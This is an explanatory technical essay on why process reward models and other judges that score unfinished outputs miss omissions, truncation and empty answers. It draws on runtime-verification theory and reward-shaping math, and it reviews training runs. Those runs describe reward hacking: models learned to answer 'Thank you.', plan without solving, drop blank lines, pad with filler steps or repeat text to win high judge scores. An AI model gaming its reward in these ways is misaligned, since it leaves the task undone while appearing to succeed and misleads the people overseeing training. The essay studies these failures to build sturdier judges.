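# Why AI judges that read unfinished outputs miss omissions, truncation and empty answers

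## How a judge scores an output, and three ways an output can be incomplete

An automated judge is a model or program that scores another model's output, or accepts or rejects it. Developers of language models use judges to pick the best of many candidate answers and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Many judges score an answer piece by piece, basing each score only on the text so far. These judges struggle to detect missing material, because a good beginning is the same text whether the answer continues or stops there.

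A school algebra problem shows the difficulty. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use it to illustrate how people mark the steps of a solution. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. A full solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, multiplies out to 5x = 6x − 14 and arrives at x = 14. (The fraction is 14/35.) Now take three bad outputs:

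- The first introduces x and 3x − 7 and then states that the numerator is 14. The equation and the work of solving it are missing. This is an omission: required content is absent from an output that otherwise looks complete.
- The second follows the full solution as far as 5x = 6x − 14 and stops there. This is truncation.
- The third reads "Thank you." This is an empty answer, with no content that bears on the task. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, report a training run in which a model learned to give this very reply.

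None of the three outputs contains a false statement. Only the first has a gap in its reasoning, which a careful reader can spot because the 14 appears without explanation.

### What the judge reads

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works from left to right, predicting each token from all the earlier ones (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). One special token, the end marker, carries no text, and generation stops when the model produces it. Generation also stops if the output reaches a length limit, even without an end marker. Cheng and colleagues set their limit at 8,192 tokens and tracked how often it cut an answer off.

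Most of these judges are language models, and most language models have a causal mask, which lets the computation at each position use only the text up to and including that position. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that the mask suits a judge of partial answers, since the score at any position depends on exactly the text produced so far. The drawback is that the score after the fourth line of the algebra solution is the same whether or not a fifth line follows.

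The position in the text where a judge's score is taken therefore matters a good deal. An ordinary reward model is trained on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and its score is a single number taken at the end marker. Its training ignores every earlier position, and the numbers there are close to noise. Nikulkov gave seven such models only the first half of each answer in a pair and tested whether they could pick the better answer. They chose correctly in 48 to 60 percent of pairs, compared with 84 to 94 percent when they had the full text.

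An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole answer and learns from labels that record whether the final answer was correct. A process reward model gives a score after each step, typically a line or a paragraph. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout for process reward models. The judge's input is the question followed by the steps, with a double line break after each step, and the judge computes a score from the network's internal state at every break. The break after the last step is identical to the others, so unless the designer adds an end marker, nothing at that position distinguishes the last step of a finished answer from a step in the middle of a longer one.

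In symbols, the score after step t is

r_t = f(question, s_1, …, s_t),

where s_1 to s_t are the steps so far. Step t + 1 does not appear in the formula. Neither does the total number of steps.

The function f comes in two forms. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a judge discriminative if it turns its internal state directly into a number between 0 and 1, and generative if it first writes a critique and then derives the score from it. In the survey's formula, the critique of step t is based only on steps 1 to t. A generative judge can therefore write a long critique of a prefix (the part of an output up to a given point) without being able to tell whether more is coming.

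Process reward models became popular because they can pick correct solutions more often than outcome reward models. Lightman and colleagues had both kinds of judge choose among 100 candidate solutions to each question from a set of recent science and mathematics exams. The process judge's choice was right 72.9 percent of the time, the outcome judge's 63.8 percent, and a majority vote among the candidates 61.3 percent.

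### Two meanings of a step score

A step score of 0.9 can mean two quite different things.

It can mean that the solution very probably contains no error so far. Jia and colleagues define a prefix as faulty once any step in it is false or does not follow from what came before, and it stays faulty whatever comes later. The classic labels for this meaning come from Lightman and colleagues, who had human labellers mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, mostly stopping at the first negative one. They gathered about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions.

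Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and positive if it also moved towards the solution. The instructions required progress for a positive mark because, in an early phase, some solutions got stuck in endless runs of sensible neutral steps that led almost nowhere. But when the researchers turned the marks into scores, they counted neutral as positive, because the judge then picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of test problems instead of 77.4 percent. That is a fair choice for ranking finished answers, but the score no longer separates a correct step that advances the work from one that does not. The labellers also marked only the steps in front of them, so a step that was never written had no mark of its own.

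The other meaning is a forecast. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, define the quality of a prefix as

p_t = Pr(final answer is correct | question, s_1, …, s_t).

Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by sampling continuations. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a second model finish each partial solution eight times and compared the resulting answers with the known one. Suppose that six of eight continuations from "the denominator is 3x − 7" reach the correct answer, 14. The soft label is the share that succeeded, 0.75. The hard label is 1, as it would be if only one continuation had succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained on the hard labels for convenience, although these are generous to partial solutions that rarely lead to the correct answer.

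Soft labels are also noisy. Li and colleagues used sixteen continuations per prefix. If the true probability of success is one half, the number of successes will be below six or above ten about one time in five. To address this, they trained a judge to predict both the probability and how far to trust that prediction. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs, still describes most step labels as coming from human annotators or sampled continuations.

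What a score is taken to mean matters quite a lot for finding errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that a logically correct step need not be more likely to lead to a correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that training a step checker on labels derived from continuations turns it into a predictor of success, and Jia and colleagues add that such labels make the mistake hard to locate. The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuation, since a strong model can reach a correct answer from a beginning that a weak one cannot.

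The choice matters much less for incomplete outputs, because both meanings lead to scores that are too high. The solution that stops at 5x = 6x − 14 contains no error, and almost any competent continuation would reach 14, so it deserves a high score under either meaning. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error either, and a model that solves easy algebra may well go on to solve this problem after an odd opening. The first meaning leaves open whether the text continues, while the second assumes that it does, because a second model always completed the unfinished prefixes when they were labelled.

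### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce the step scores to one number. There are four common aggregation rules. For a solution with step scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 they give:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | smallest step score | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Last step | score after the final step | 0.9 |

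Wang and colleagues score a solution by the minimum of its step scores, so it is only as good as its worst step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. In their tests, the product did only slightly better than the minimum (78.2 percent against 77.6), and they note that it is slightly biased against solutions with many steps.

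*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found that using the last step's score alone beat the other rules tested, even though it discards the 0.6. This is less surprising given that the judge in that work produced forecasts, and the forecast after the final step is based on everything before it. Summing the scores comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of an action is conventionally the total of the rewards that follow it. Cheng and colleagues object that this total can grow with the number of steps, and they use the minimum instead.

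As long as scores lie between 0 and 1, adding a step can never raise the minimum or the product, so stopping early can give a higher score under those rules. Adding a step can never lower the sum, so that rule rewards padding. Under the last-step rule, adding a step can raise or lower the score. All four rules use only the scores of steps in the output, and none has a term for a required step that is missing.

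### Why judge unfinished text at all

Judges score unfinished outputs mainly for use in search. In beam search, a program keeps a handful of unfinished solutions, extends each by a step, scores the results and drops the weakest. It has to score them before they are finished so that it can avoid generating the rest of the bad ones. In *ReProbe* (2025), beam search ranks candidates by the score of the current prefix, whereas choosing among completed solutions can use the minimum score over all steps. Li and colleagues defend the prefix-based score because a judge used in search has to evaluate a partial solution before its continuation exists.

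Within search, the assumption that the text will go on is true, because every candidate is unfinished and the program will extend the ones it keeps. The candidates should also be of similar length, as a recent experiment shows with coding agents (language models that work through a software task over many actions). *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a judge built to rank unfinished runs that have all reached the same cutoff. The researchers then tested it across different cutoffs by scoring one run for each of 500 software-repair tasks every ten steps up to step 100. The scores rose as the runs got longer but did not become correspondingly better at predicting success. The paper concludes that the judge is suitable for comparing runs of equal length but not as a general reward for steps.

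Reinforcement learning uses the same scores, and they can improve training. With a reward after every step, Wang and colleagues raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on a set of grade-school word problems. But the assumption can be false in this setting, because the model being trained determines where its output ends. It may produce only a promising beginning and still receive the score for one.

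### Two different failures

Cheng and colleagues attribute the high scores for "Thank you." to the causal mask, because their judge worked from left to right and had no sign that nothing followed. But the mask causes this problem only when the judge also takes its score at a position before any sign of the end. An ordinary reward model has the same mask, but it takes its score at the end marker, so its input includes a sign that the answer is over.

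First, a judge can pass an incomplete output because its input doesn't show that the output has ended. A larger or better-trained model given the same input would lack this information too.

The second way a judge can miss an omission is to overlook it even though the input shows that the output has ended. Lambert reprints the instructions for a judge in MT-Bench, a test of chat models. They put each answer between lines marking its start and end, then ask for a verdict. Because the verdict comes after the whole answer, the mask doesn't block any of the answer from the judge. If the judge approves the algebra solution that skips to 14, the reason can't be that it couldn't tell the answer had ended. To catch the gap, it would have to compare the answer with what a full answer requires, and its input often has no list of requirements. Even a list may not be enough. Liu and colleagues discuss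 judges that score against a rubric, a written set of criteria, and warn that a rubric missing an important requirement can lead to a misleading score accompanied by a fluent critique.

The two failures need different fixes. An end marker, or a flag that the output is final, supplies the information missing in the first but doesn't fix the second. Scoring the same truncated answer with and without an explicit end marker is a rough test that can help tell them apart. If the marker lowers the score, missing information was at least part of the problem. If the score doesn't change, the judge had the information and didn't use it, though a judge that never saw the marker in training may ignore it for that reason alone. Either failure can let truncated and empty answers through. An omission that still ends in a final answer, like the leap to 14, gets through mostly because of the second failure,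 since knowing that the output is over doesn't reveal what was left out of the middle.

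## What an unfinished output can and cannot show: the formal argument

Scoring a prefix is much like checking a program while it is still running, a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Their results show which faults a prefix can reveal and which it can't, and help explain why a model in training may gain by stopping early.

### Prohibitions and requirements

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Lamport divided the claims to be proved about a program into two types. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen ("safety" here has nothing to do with harm). A liveness property is a claim that something must happen. One of Lamport's examples of safety is partial correctness, which means that, given correct input, the program never stops with a wrong output. A program that runs forever and produces nothing is therefore partially correct.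 The matching liveness property is termination, the claim that the program does stop.

In the algebra problem, "no line is false" is a safety property, and "the solution states the numerator" is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave both ideas exact definitions. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops counts as repeating its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences, namely the ones that satisfy it. The definitions are then:

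- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

So a violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property, by definition, can still be satisfied by some continuation of any finite prefix. A judge therefore can't refute a liveness requirement from a prefix, because that would mean showing that no continuation meets it. The solution that breaks off at 5x = 6x − 14 can still continue to x = 14, and so can an output that so far contains only "Thank you."

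With a deadline, as in "State the numerator within 8,192 tokens", the requirement becomes a safety property, because a text that reaches token 8,192 without the numerator has permanently failed. The deadline is little help to a judge that has read only the first twenty tokens.

Most of what people want from an answer combines the two types, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their construction shows what a judge of prefixes misses. Let P be "every line is true and the solution states the numerator". The smallest safety property that contains P is "every line is true". It also admits sequences that P excludes, in which every line is true but the numerator is never stated. Removing those sequences from the set of all sequences leaves a liveness property, and its intersection with "every line is true" is P.

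If a judge can reject an output only when no continuation could repair the prefix it has read, it can enforce only the requirement that every line is true. The aimless runs of correct steps that Lightman and colleagues' labellers encountered meet this requirement but do not satisfy P.

### Why an empty output passes

Suppose a judge works from a list of prohibitions: no false statement, no arithmetic slip, no unsupported step. An output must contain text to break any of them, so an empty output breaks none. Adding prohibitions doesn't help, because, as Alpern and Schneider note, the intersection of safety properties is also a safety property. An empty output fails only those lists that no output could satisfy. The software newsletter Computer Things makes the same point about whole systems: a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A ban on irrelevant text would catch an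 output of "Thank you.", but the model could still satisfy the ban by writing nothing.

Hardware engineers met a version of this problem in simulation, where a test often stops before the design has finished what it was doing. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, set out three ways to grade such a cut-off run:

- The weak view passes the run if nothing has gone wrong yet.
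- The strong view passes it only if the run already contains everything needed to settle the matter in its favour.
- The neutral view treats the run as if it were complete, so an unbroken prohibition passes and an unmet requirement fails.

An empty run passes every test under the weak view and fails every test under the strong one. Eisner and colleagues also proved that a run passes a test under the weak view if and only if every beginning of that run does.

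A "no error so far" score uses the weak view. If a judge using this score accepts the full algebra solution, then to be consistent it must also accept every truncation of that solution, including an empty one. Better training can't change this, because accepting them is correct when the question is whether there has been an error so far. The weak view can even pass both a claim and its opposite. For example, a run of one step passes both "p holds two steps from now" and "p does not hold two steps from now". A weak pass therefore gives no information about anything beyond the text.

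### True, false or inconclusive

A monitor is a program that watches another program run and reports whether it meets a specification. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs a third verdict, besides true and false, for a run in progress. They write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for claims about the order of events, such as "always p" and "eventually p". Their monitor returns true if every continuation of the run satisfies the specification, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

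Their example is the rule that a bad event must not happen before a program calls its set-up function. The rule becomes permanently true if the call comes first and permanently false if the bad event does. Until one of them happens, the monitor can't determine whether the rule holds, and reporting "true" would hide that a violation is still possible.

For an algebra solution that might go on without limit, three requirements behave as follows.

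| Requirement | While more text may follow | Once the end is known |
|---|---|---|
| No line is false | false at the first false line, otherwise inconclusive | true if no false line appeared |
| The solution states the numerator | true once it does, otherwise inconclusive | false if it never did |
| Every unknown introduced is later solved for | always inconclusive | true or false |

The case in the last row is common. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which the monitor only ever returns "inconclusive" for 43 of 97 formulas drawn from a collection of common software specifications. One example is the claim that every request eventually gets an answer. The monitor can never confirm this, because a new request can always arrive, or refute it, because an old request can still get its reply.

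In another paper, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer and colleagues split "inconclusive" in two. An "always" claim that has not yet been violated is possibly true, and an "eventually" claim that has not yet been fulfilled is possibly false. This split would suit a judge of answers well because it separates "no mistakes yet" from "nothing delivered yet". A single step score merges these cases because neither of its two meanings distinguishes work that is still outstanding.

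Fischer instead proposes a monitor that always answers true or false and attaches a level of confidence, which is close to a forecast score. It assumes that the system moves at random between a finite number of states, with fixed probabilities, none of them below a known minimum. The monitor builds the system most likely to have produced the run so far, using only the states and moves already observed. In that system, the probability that the run will satisfy the claim is either 0 or 1, and the monitor answers false or true accordingly. It sets its confidence by comparing how well this system explains the run with how well the best system with the opposite verdict explains it. Fischer proves that the verdict eventually becomes correct and that confidence then grows without bound.

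Both guarantees require a run that continues and a system that doesn't change. A language model in training meets neither condition, because the model itself determines when its output ends and each update changes its probabilities.

### What an end marker adds

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine what the same notation means when every run is finite. Their version has an expression, *Last*, that is true only at the final instant, and so is never true on an infinite run. "Eventually p" means that p holds at some instant up to and including the last, so anyone who has the whole run and can recognise p can check the claim by reading to the end. "At every point, p holds then or later" means that p recurs endlessly on an infinite run, but on a finite one it means only that p holds at the last instant.

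Like *Last*, an end marker identifies the end of the output, but it appears in the text itself. A developer can therefore replace the requirement to give the numerator with a prohibition on writing the end marker before the numerator. Any breach then occurs at the end marker, where a judge can identify it. The prohibition is weaker than the original requirement because a text that never ends also obeys it, but in practice the length limit prevents endless texts. An output cut off at the limit has no end marker, so the program that cut it off has to send the judge a flag instead.

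Even with the marker, spotting that a proof never dealt with one of its cases takes a grasp of what the proof needed.

### Why stopping can pay

In reinforcement learning, the model adapts to the judge's scores, so it can have an incentive to produce the omissions, truncation and empty answers that the judge misses.

Take forecast scores first, and assume they are perfectly calibrated: of all the prefixes with a score of 0.8, exactly 80 percent lead to a correct answer when the model carries on. Write p_t for the score after step t. Then

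E[p_{t+1} | question, s_1, …, s_t] = p_t.

The average score after the next step equals the score now, because both are calculated from the same successes, one before the step and the other after it. Continuing therefore cannot raise a model's score on average, but it can spread the scores out, with attempts that go well rising and the others falling.

The minimum rule counts drops in the score but ignores rises. The lowest score in an attempt can't exceed the first score, so the average minimum can't either. The two are equal only if the score never falls below its starting value. Because the average score must stay at that value, a score that never falls below it can't rise above it either, and the attempt resolves none of the doubt. Any attempt that resolves some of the doubt therefore has a lower expected minimum than stopping at once.

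Suppose that the model solves a problem 80 percent of the time and that its second step settles the matter. After a routine first step the score is 0.8. After the second it is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The expected minimum of an attempt is

0.8 × min(0.8, 1) + 0.2 × min(0.8, 0) = 0.64.

A model that stops after the first step keeps 0.80. The other rules give:

| Rule | Stop after step 1 | Attempt, on average |
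|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of correct answers | 0 | 0.80 |

Under the minimum and the product, a stopped answer ties with every successful attempt and beats every failed one. The last-step rule gives a finished answer and a promising opening the same score, so stopping wins if the opening is scored even slightly higher. The sum ranks the full attempt higher here, but only because it is longer.

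For a solve rate of p, the score is p for stopping and p² for attempting. The difference is largest at p = 0.5, where attempting halves the score. The incentive to stop almost vanishes on problems that the model nearly always solves.

Settling the doubt over more steps lowers the expected minimum further. Suppose the second step moves the score from 0.8 to either 1 or 0.6, with equal chances, and a third step moves any score of 0.6 to either 1 or 0. The model still solves the problem 80 percent of the time, but the expected minimum falls to 0.58. If the score moves in many tiny steps, the expected minimum falls to about 0.48. A judge that updates its score often during an attempt therefore penalises the attempt more than a judge that changes its score only at the end.

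These scores are no longer calibrated once the model starts stopping early, but updating the judge removes only part of the problem. If the model always stops after the first step, its chance of a correct answer from there is 0, and an updated judge would give that score. If it stops there only half the time, the calibrated score drops to 0.4, so stopping earns 0.40 and an attempt earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Each update shrinks both amounts but keeps their order, because the judge still gives the prefix the same score whether the model has stopped or is about to continue.

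"No error so far" scores create the same incentive more directly. A judge might give "Thank you." a score of 0.98, because it contains almost nothing that could be wrong, and give each of five correct algebra steps 0.97, because a judge is seldom entirely sure of an equation.

| Rule | "Thank you." | Five correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Sum | 0.98 | 4.85 |
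| Last step | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The empty answer wins under three of the four rules, even though the judge has made no mistake. If the product is the probability that every step is correct, 0.86 for five steps and 0.98 for none are both reasonable. The error is using these two numbers to decide which answer is better.

A more confident judge would eliminate the tiny margins under the minimum and last-step rules. If it gave every correct step a score of 1, a correct solution would tie with "Thank you." under every rule but the sum. But an attempt may contain a mistake. If the model makes a mistake in one attempt in five and the judge always catches it, attempts average 0.8 under the minimum rule, while the empty answer still gets 1.

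Adding up the step scores doesn't solve this either, since six lines of "Thank you." would earn 5.88. Multiplying the scores amounts to adding their logarithms, none of which is above zero. A sum rewards a model for continuing when the added numbers are positive and for stopping when they are negative.

### The repair from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning normally treats expected future reward as zero once an episode (here, one complete answer) has ended, because nothing more will happen. The value of the finished answer is the reward it has actually earned. Future reward is forecast only for states from which the model will continue.

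The simplest way to apply this is to replace the final step's score with the true result. In the example with a solve rate of 0.8, the answer that stops after step one then scores 0 under all four rules, while an attempt still averages 0.64 under the minimum. The incentive now favors attempting the problem over stopping early. Under the sum, however, a model could still write ten promising steps at 0.8 each and stop, scoring 7.2 from the first nine.

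Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. They choose a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and the judge's score as Φ, each step earns the change in the score rather than the score itself. Over a whole answer the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is Φ(end) − Φ(start). Ten steps of padding at a constant score add nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of addition may change it, unless one knows more about the task. A plain sum of step scores is not a difference of potentials, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

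After the intermediate potentials cancel, the potential of the final state remains, and it matters when answers can end in different states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this potential has to be zero to guarantee that shaping doesn't change which policy is best. For example, take a harder problem with a solve rate of 0.3 and a true reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The potential is the judge's "no error so far" score, which is 0.98 after "Thank you.", 0.97 after a correct solution, and 0 after a failed one, because the judge has caught the error. The starting potential is the same for every answer to the question, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If the final potential is kept, "Thank you." scores 0.98, while attempting the problem scores 0.3 × (1 + 0.97) ≈ 0.59 on average. If the final potential is set to zero,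 "Thank you." scores 0 and an attempt averages 0.3.

| Potential of the finished answer | "Thank you." | Attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's score | 0 + 0.98 = 0.98 | 0.3 × (1 + 0.97) = 0.59 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.30 |

If finished answers keep their potential, giving up is better than attempting on every problem the model solves less than about half the time. If their potential is set to zero, attempting is always better.

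With the repair, the potential is zero at the end, so every answer to a given question receives the same total from the judge. The judge can therefore speed up learning but can't affect which answer is best, which depends entirely on the true reward. Mathematics problems with a known answer have a true reward. For an essay or legal advice, the judge's opinion is often the only reward, and then someone has to judge the finished text for completeness. The true reward is also only as good as the check behind it. A program that compares final answers gives full marks to the algebra solution that jumps to 14.

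### What the causal mask hides

At the last position of an output, the causal mask hides no text, because none comes later. A score computed there can draw on every word the model wrote, and the input lacks only the fact that nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues attribute high scores on empty replies to the mask, but it hides less than that explanation suggests.

How high a score an answer gets without that fact depends on the judge's training. Suppose that a certain opening led to success 80 percent of the time when the writer carried on and never when the writer stopped. If q is the share of training cases in which the writer stopped, the best single score for the opening is

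(1 − q) × 0.8 + q × 0.

The score is 0.79 when q is 1 percent and 0.40 when q is 50 percent. For labels made by sampling continuations, q is zero by design. A judge trained on many finished replies consisting of "Thank you." could learn to score them low without any end marker, because a reply usually ends there. The formal argument therefore implies only that the score can't depend on whether the answer is finished, not that an empty answer must get a high score.

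The mask does matter when a judge reads a full solution once and scores it at every break, because it makes the last break look like all the others. Without the mask, the judge could read in both directions and detect that only the last break has no text after it. But the end of the input is the end of the answer only if the judge never receives unfinished text, and in beam search almost all the text it receives is unfinished. An end marker or a flag avoids that ambiguity and works with the mask in place.

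Only controlled tests can show whether a judge uses an end marker once it has one. The derivations also assume that the model discovers that stopping earns a reward, and only training runs can show whether it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, so a model that never answers an algebra problem with "Thank you." is never rewarded for doing so.

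## Training runs in which models learned to answer with nothing

In reinforcement learning, models have learned to stop because stopping was rewarded. Cheng and colleagues observed this while investigating why process reward models, which rank finished solutions well, so often ruin training.

### The PURE experiments

They first built a judge by replacing the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with one that outputs a number, then training it on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. The judge was good by the usual measures. When it chose among 1,024 candidate solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, its choice was right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for a majority vote. It also beat the previous best result on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. Poor error detection therefore can't explain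 what happened next.

The judge then supplied rewards for training three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Each training step used 64 problems and eight answers to each. Some runs used only the judge's scores. Others used only a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches a known correct one and 0 otherwise. A third group used the judge on every problem and the verifiable reward on a tenth of them.

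Cheng and colleagues also compared two ways of turning step scores into a reward. One was the conventional sum, and the other, which they call PURE, approximates the minimum by giving the lowest-scoring steps most of the weight.

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, after the model had seen a fifth of the problems. By step 80 its average on five mathematics tests was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. Another summed run, which included checks on a tenth of the answers, also collapsed at step 25.

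With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the judge-only version reached an average of 49.3 percent. At about step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the judge's scores rose. Cheng and colleagues report the same kind of reward hacking in every run that relied on the judge alone.

### Planning, one long step, and no steps

The researchers describe three failures, each with a different cause. In the first, the model plans a solution but never carries it out. The scores below are for the steps of an answer they print, in which the first three steps are planning and the other six are the solution. This judge can give negative scores, and gave them to the steps the researchers mark as wrong.

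| Step | Judge's score | Sum from this step on | PURE's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Leaving aside the comparison with other answers, training makes a step more likely if the total from that step on is positive and less likely if it is negative. Using the sum therefore makes the three planning steps more likely and every later step less likely, including step 4, which the judge scored at 0.90. The plan alone would have scored 2.71, higher than the whole attempt's 2.54. PURE's version makes every step less likely, and it lowers the first wrong step the most.

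A fully correct solution would have earned more than either, but the model can't write one reliably, whereas it can always write a plan. In another printed example, the task is to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms. The answer has seven steps with headings, and the last step proposes adding the earlier results to get the final value, but the earlier steps contain no results. At a glance, the answer still looks like a finished solution.

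The second failure, an answer written as one enormous step, came from a different part of the training method, the baseline. Training compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same problem. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step once for every step in the answer. Suppose every answer has a total reward of 0.8 and a typical answer has five steps, so the average per step is 0.16. A five-step answer ends up with 0.8 − 5 × 0.16 = 0, while a one-step answer ends up with 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64.

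The software started a new step at every blank line, so the model stopped leaving blank lines. In one answer, the model worked through a whole geometry problem without a blank line and gave √545 for a length that is actually 30. The text is complete, but the judge could score it only once, which defeats the purpose of scoring step by step. Applying the baseline to tokens instead of steps removed the incentive to avoid blank lines.

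In the third failure, the model stops attempting the problem and replies "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or returns an empty response. This was the most common outcome of the judge-only runs with the minimum, and according to Cheng and colleagues, those runs always ended this way if they went on long enough. The result fits the formal argument, in which an empty answer scores higher than a real attempt under the minimum but lower under the sum.

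### The diagnosis and the remedy

Cheng and colleagues blame the third failure on the causal mask and conclude that it is inevitable with judges of this design.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They attribute a different problem, the judge's failure to penalise endless repetition, to its training data, which contained no such text. The same explanation could apply to "Thank you.", which is not a typical step in a mathematics solution. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train the judge on empty replies marked as failures, or give it an end marker, and then repeat the run. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the judge as the model's outputs change, but leave this to future work.

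Their remedy was to give about 800 of the 8,000 problems a verifiable reward and have the judge alone score the other 7,200. With the minimum, this kept training about as stable as checking every answer.

How many problems need a check depends on how much higher the judge scores an empty answer than an average attempt. The model can't tell which problems have a check, so if one in ten does and the model solves a share p of them, the checks add 0.1 × p to the average reward for an attempt. Attempting earns a higher average reward than answering with nothing only if the gap between the judge's scores is smaller than that. With p = 0.8, the gap must be below 0.08. In the formal argument's example of a judge that catches every mistake, attempts averaged 0.8 and the empty answer got 1, a gap of 0.2, so checking one problem in ten wouldn't have been enough. It was enough in these runs, but a different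 judge might require more checks.

Mixing checked answers into the reward improved test scores mainly on one test. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 53.3 percent with the mixed reward and 49.3 with the judge alone. Most of that gap comes from AMC23, one of the five tests, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0. On the other four, the averages were 46.0 and 45.4. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so the judge-only result is from before that model collapsed. Training with the mixed reward did not collapse, which is a better reason to use it than the higher scores.

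Even then, training could collapse through repetition, as it did when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the judge's scores in a mixed run. At step 361, some of the answers that the checker marked correct were highly repetitive, and some had reached the 8,192-token limit. The checker assessed only the final answer, so it gave full marks to outputs that were cut off while repeating themselves. Rewards and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365. Giving repetitive answers no reward made little difference, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

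A verifiable reward also doesn't stop a model from dropping the reasoning that leads to its answer. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the model labeled a post correctly. The model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some explanations had no real content before the final "True" or "False".

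*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A model was trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better, with a reward based on the answer and its format. Late in training, the outputs first grew very long and the rewards dropped. Then the outputs shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, while the rewards recovered to their earlier level. This suggests that the model hadn't needed the reasoning it dropped to make its choices, but readers could no longer see the reasons for them.

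Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative judges would recognise empty answers. They didn't test this, and another training run collapsed under a generative verifier.

### Padding and shrinking

Other groups have seen outputs grow instead of shrink. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the judge's step scores. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), and carried on until some steps were a single word or an emoji. The total came to 146.42. At those scores, six empty steps earned more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

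After one pass through the training data, accuracy on MATH had fallen to 11.2 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for the untrained model and 30.6 percent after training with the correctness reward alone. Every answer in this run was checked, so the problem was the relative size of the rewards. The fixed reward for a correct answer could be outweighed by a sum of other rewards that had no upper limit.

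Gao and colleagues tried two repairs:

- The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every step score and sets any positive result to zero. Filler then earns nothing, but a doubtful step still costs something.
- The second, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step and pays nothing for the last one. The intermediate scores cancel, much as they do with the potentials of Ng and colleagues, and the judge's total for the answer is just the score of its first step.

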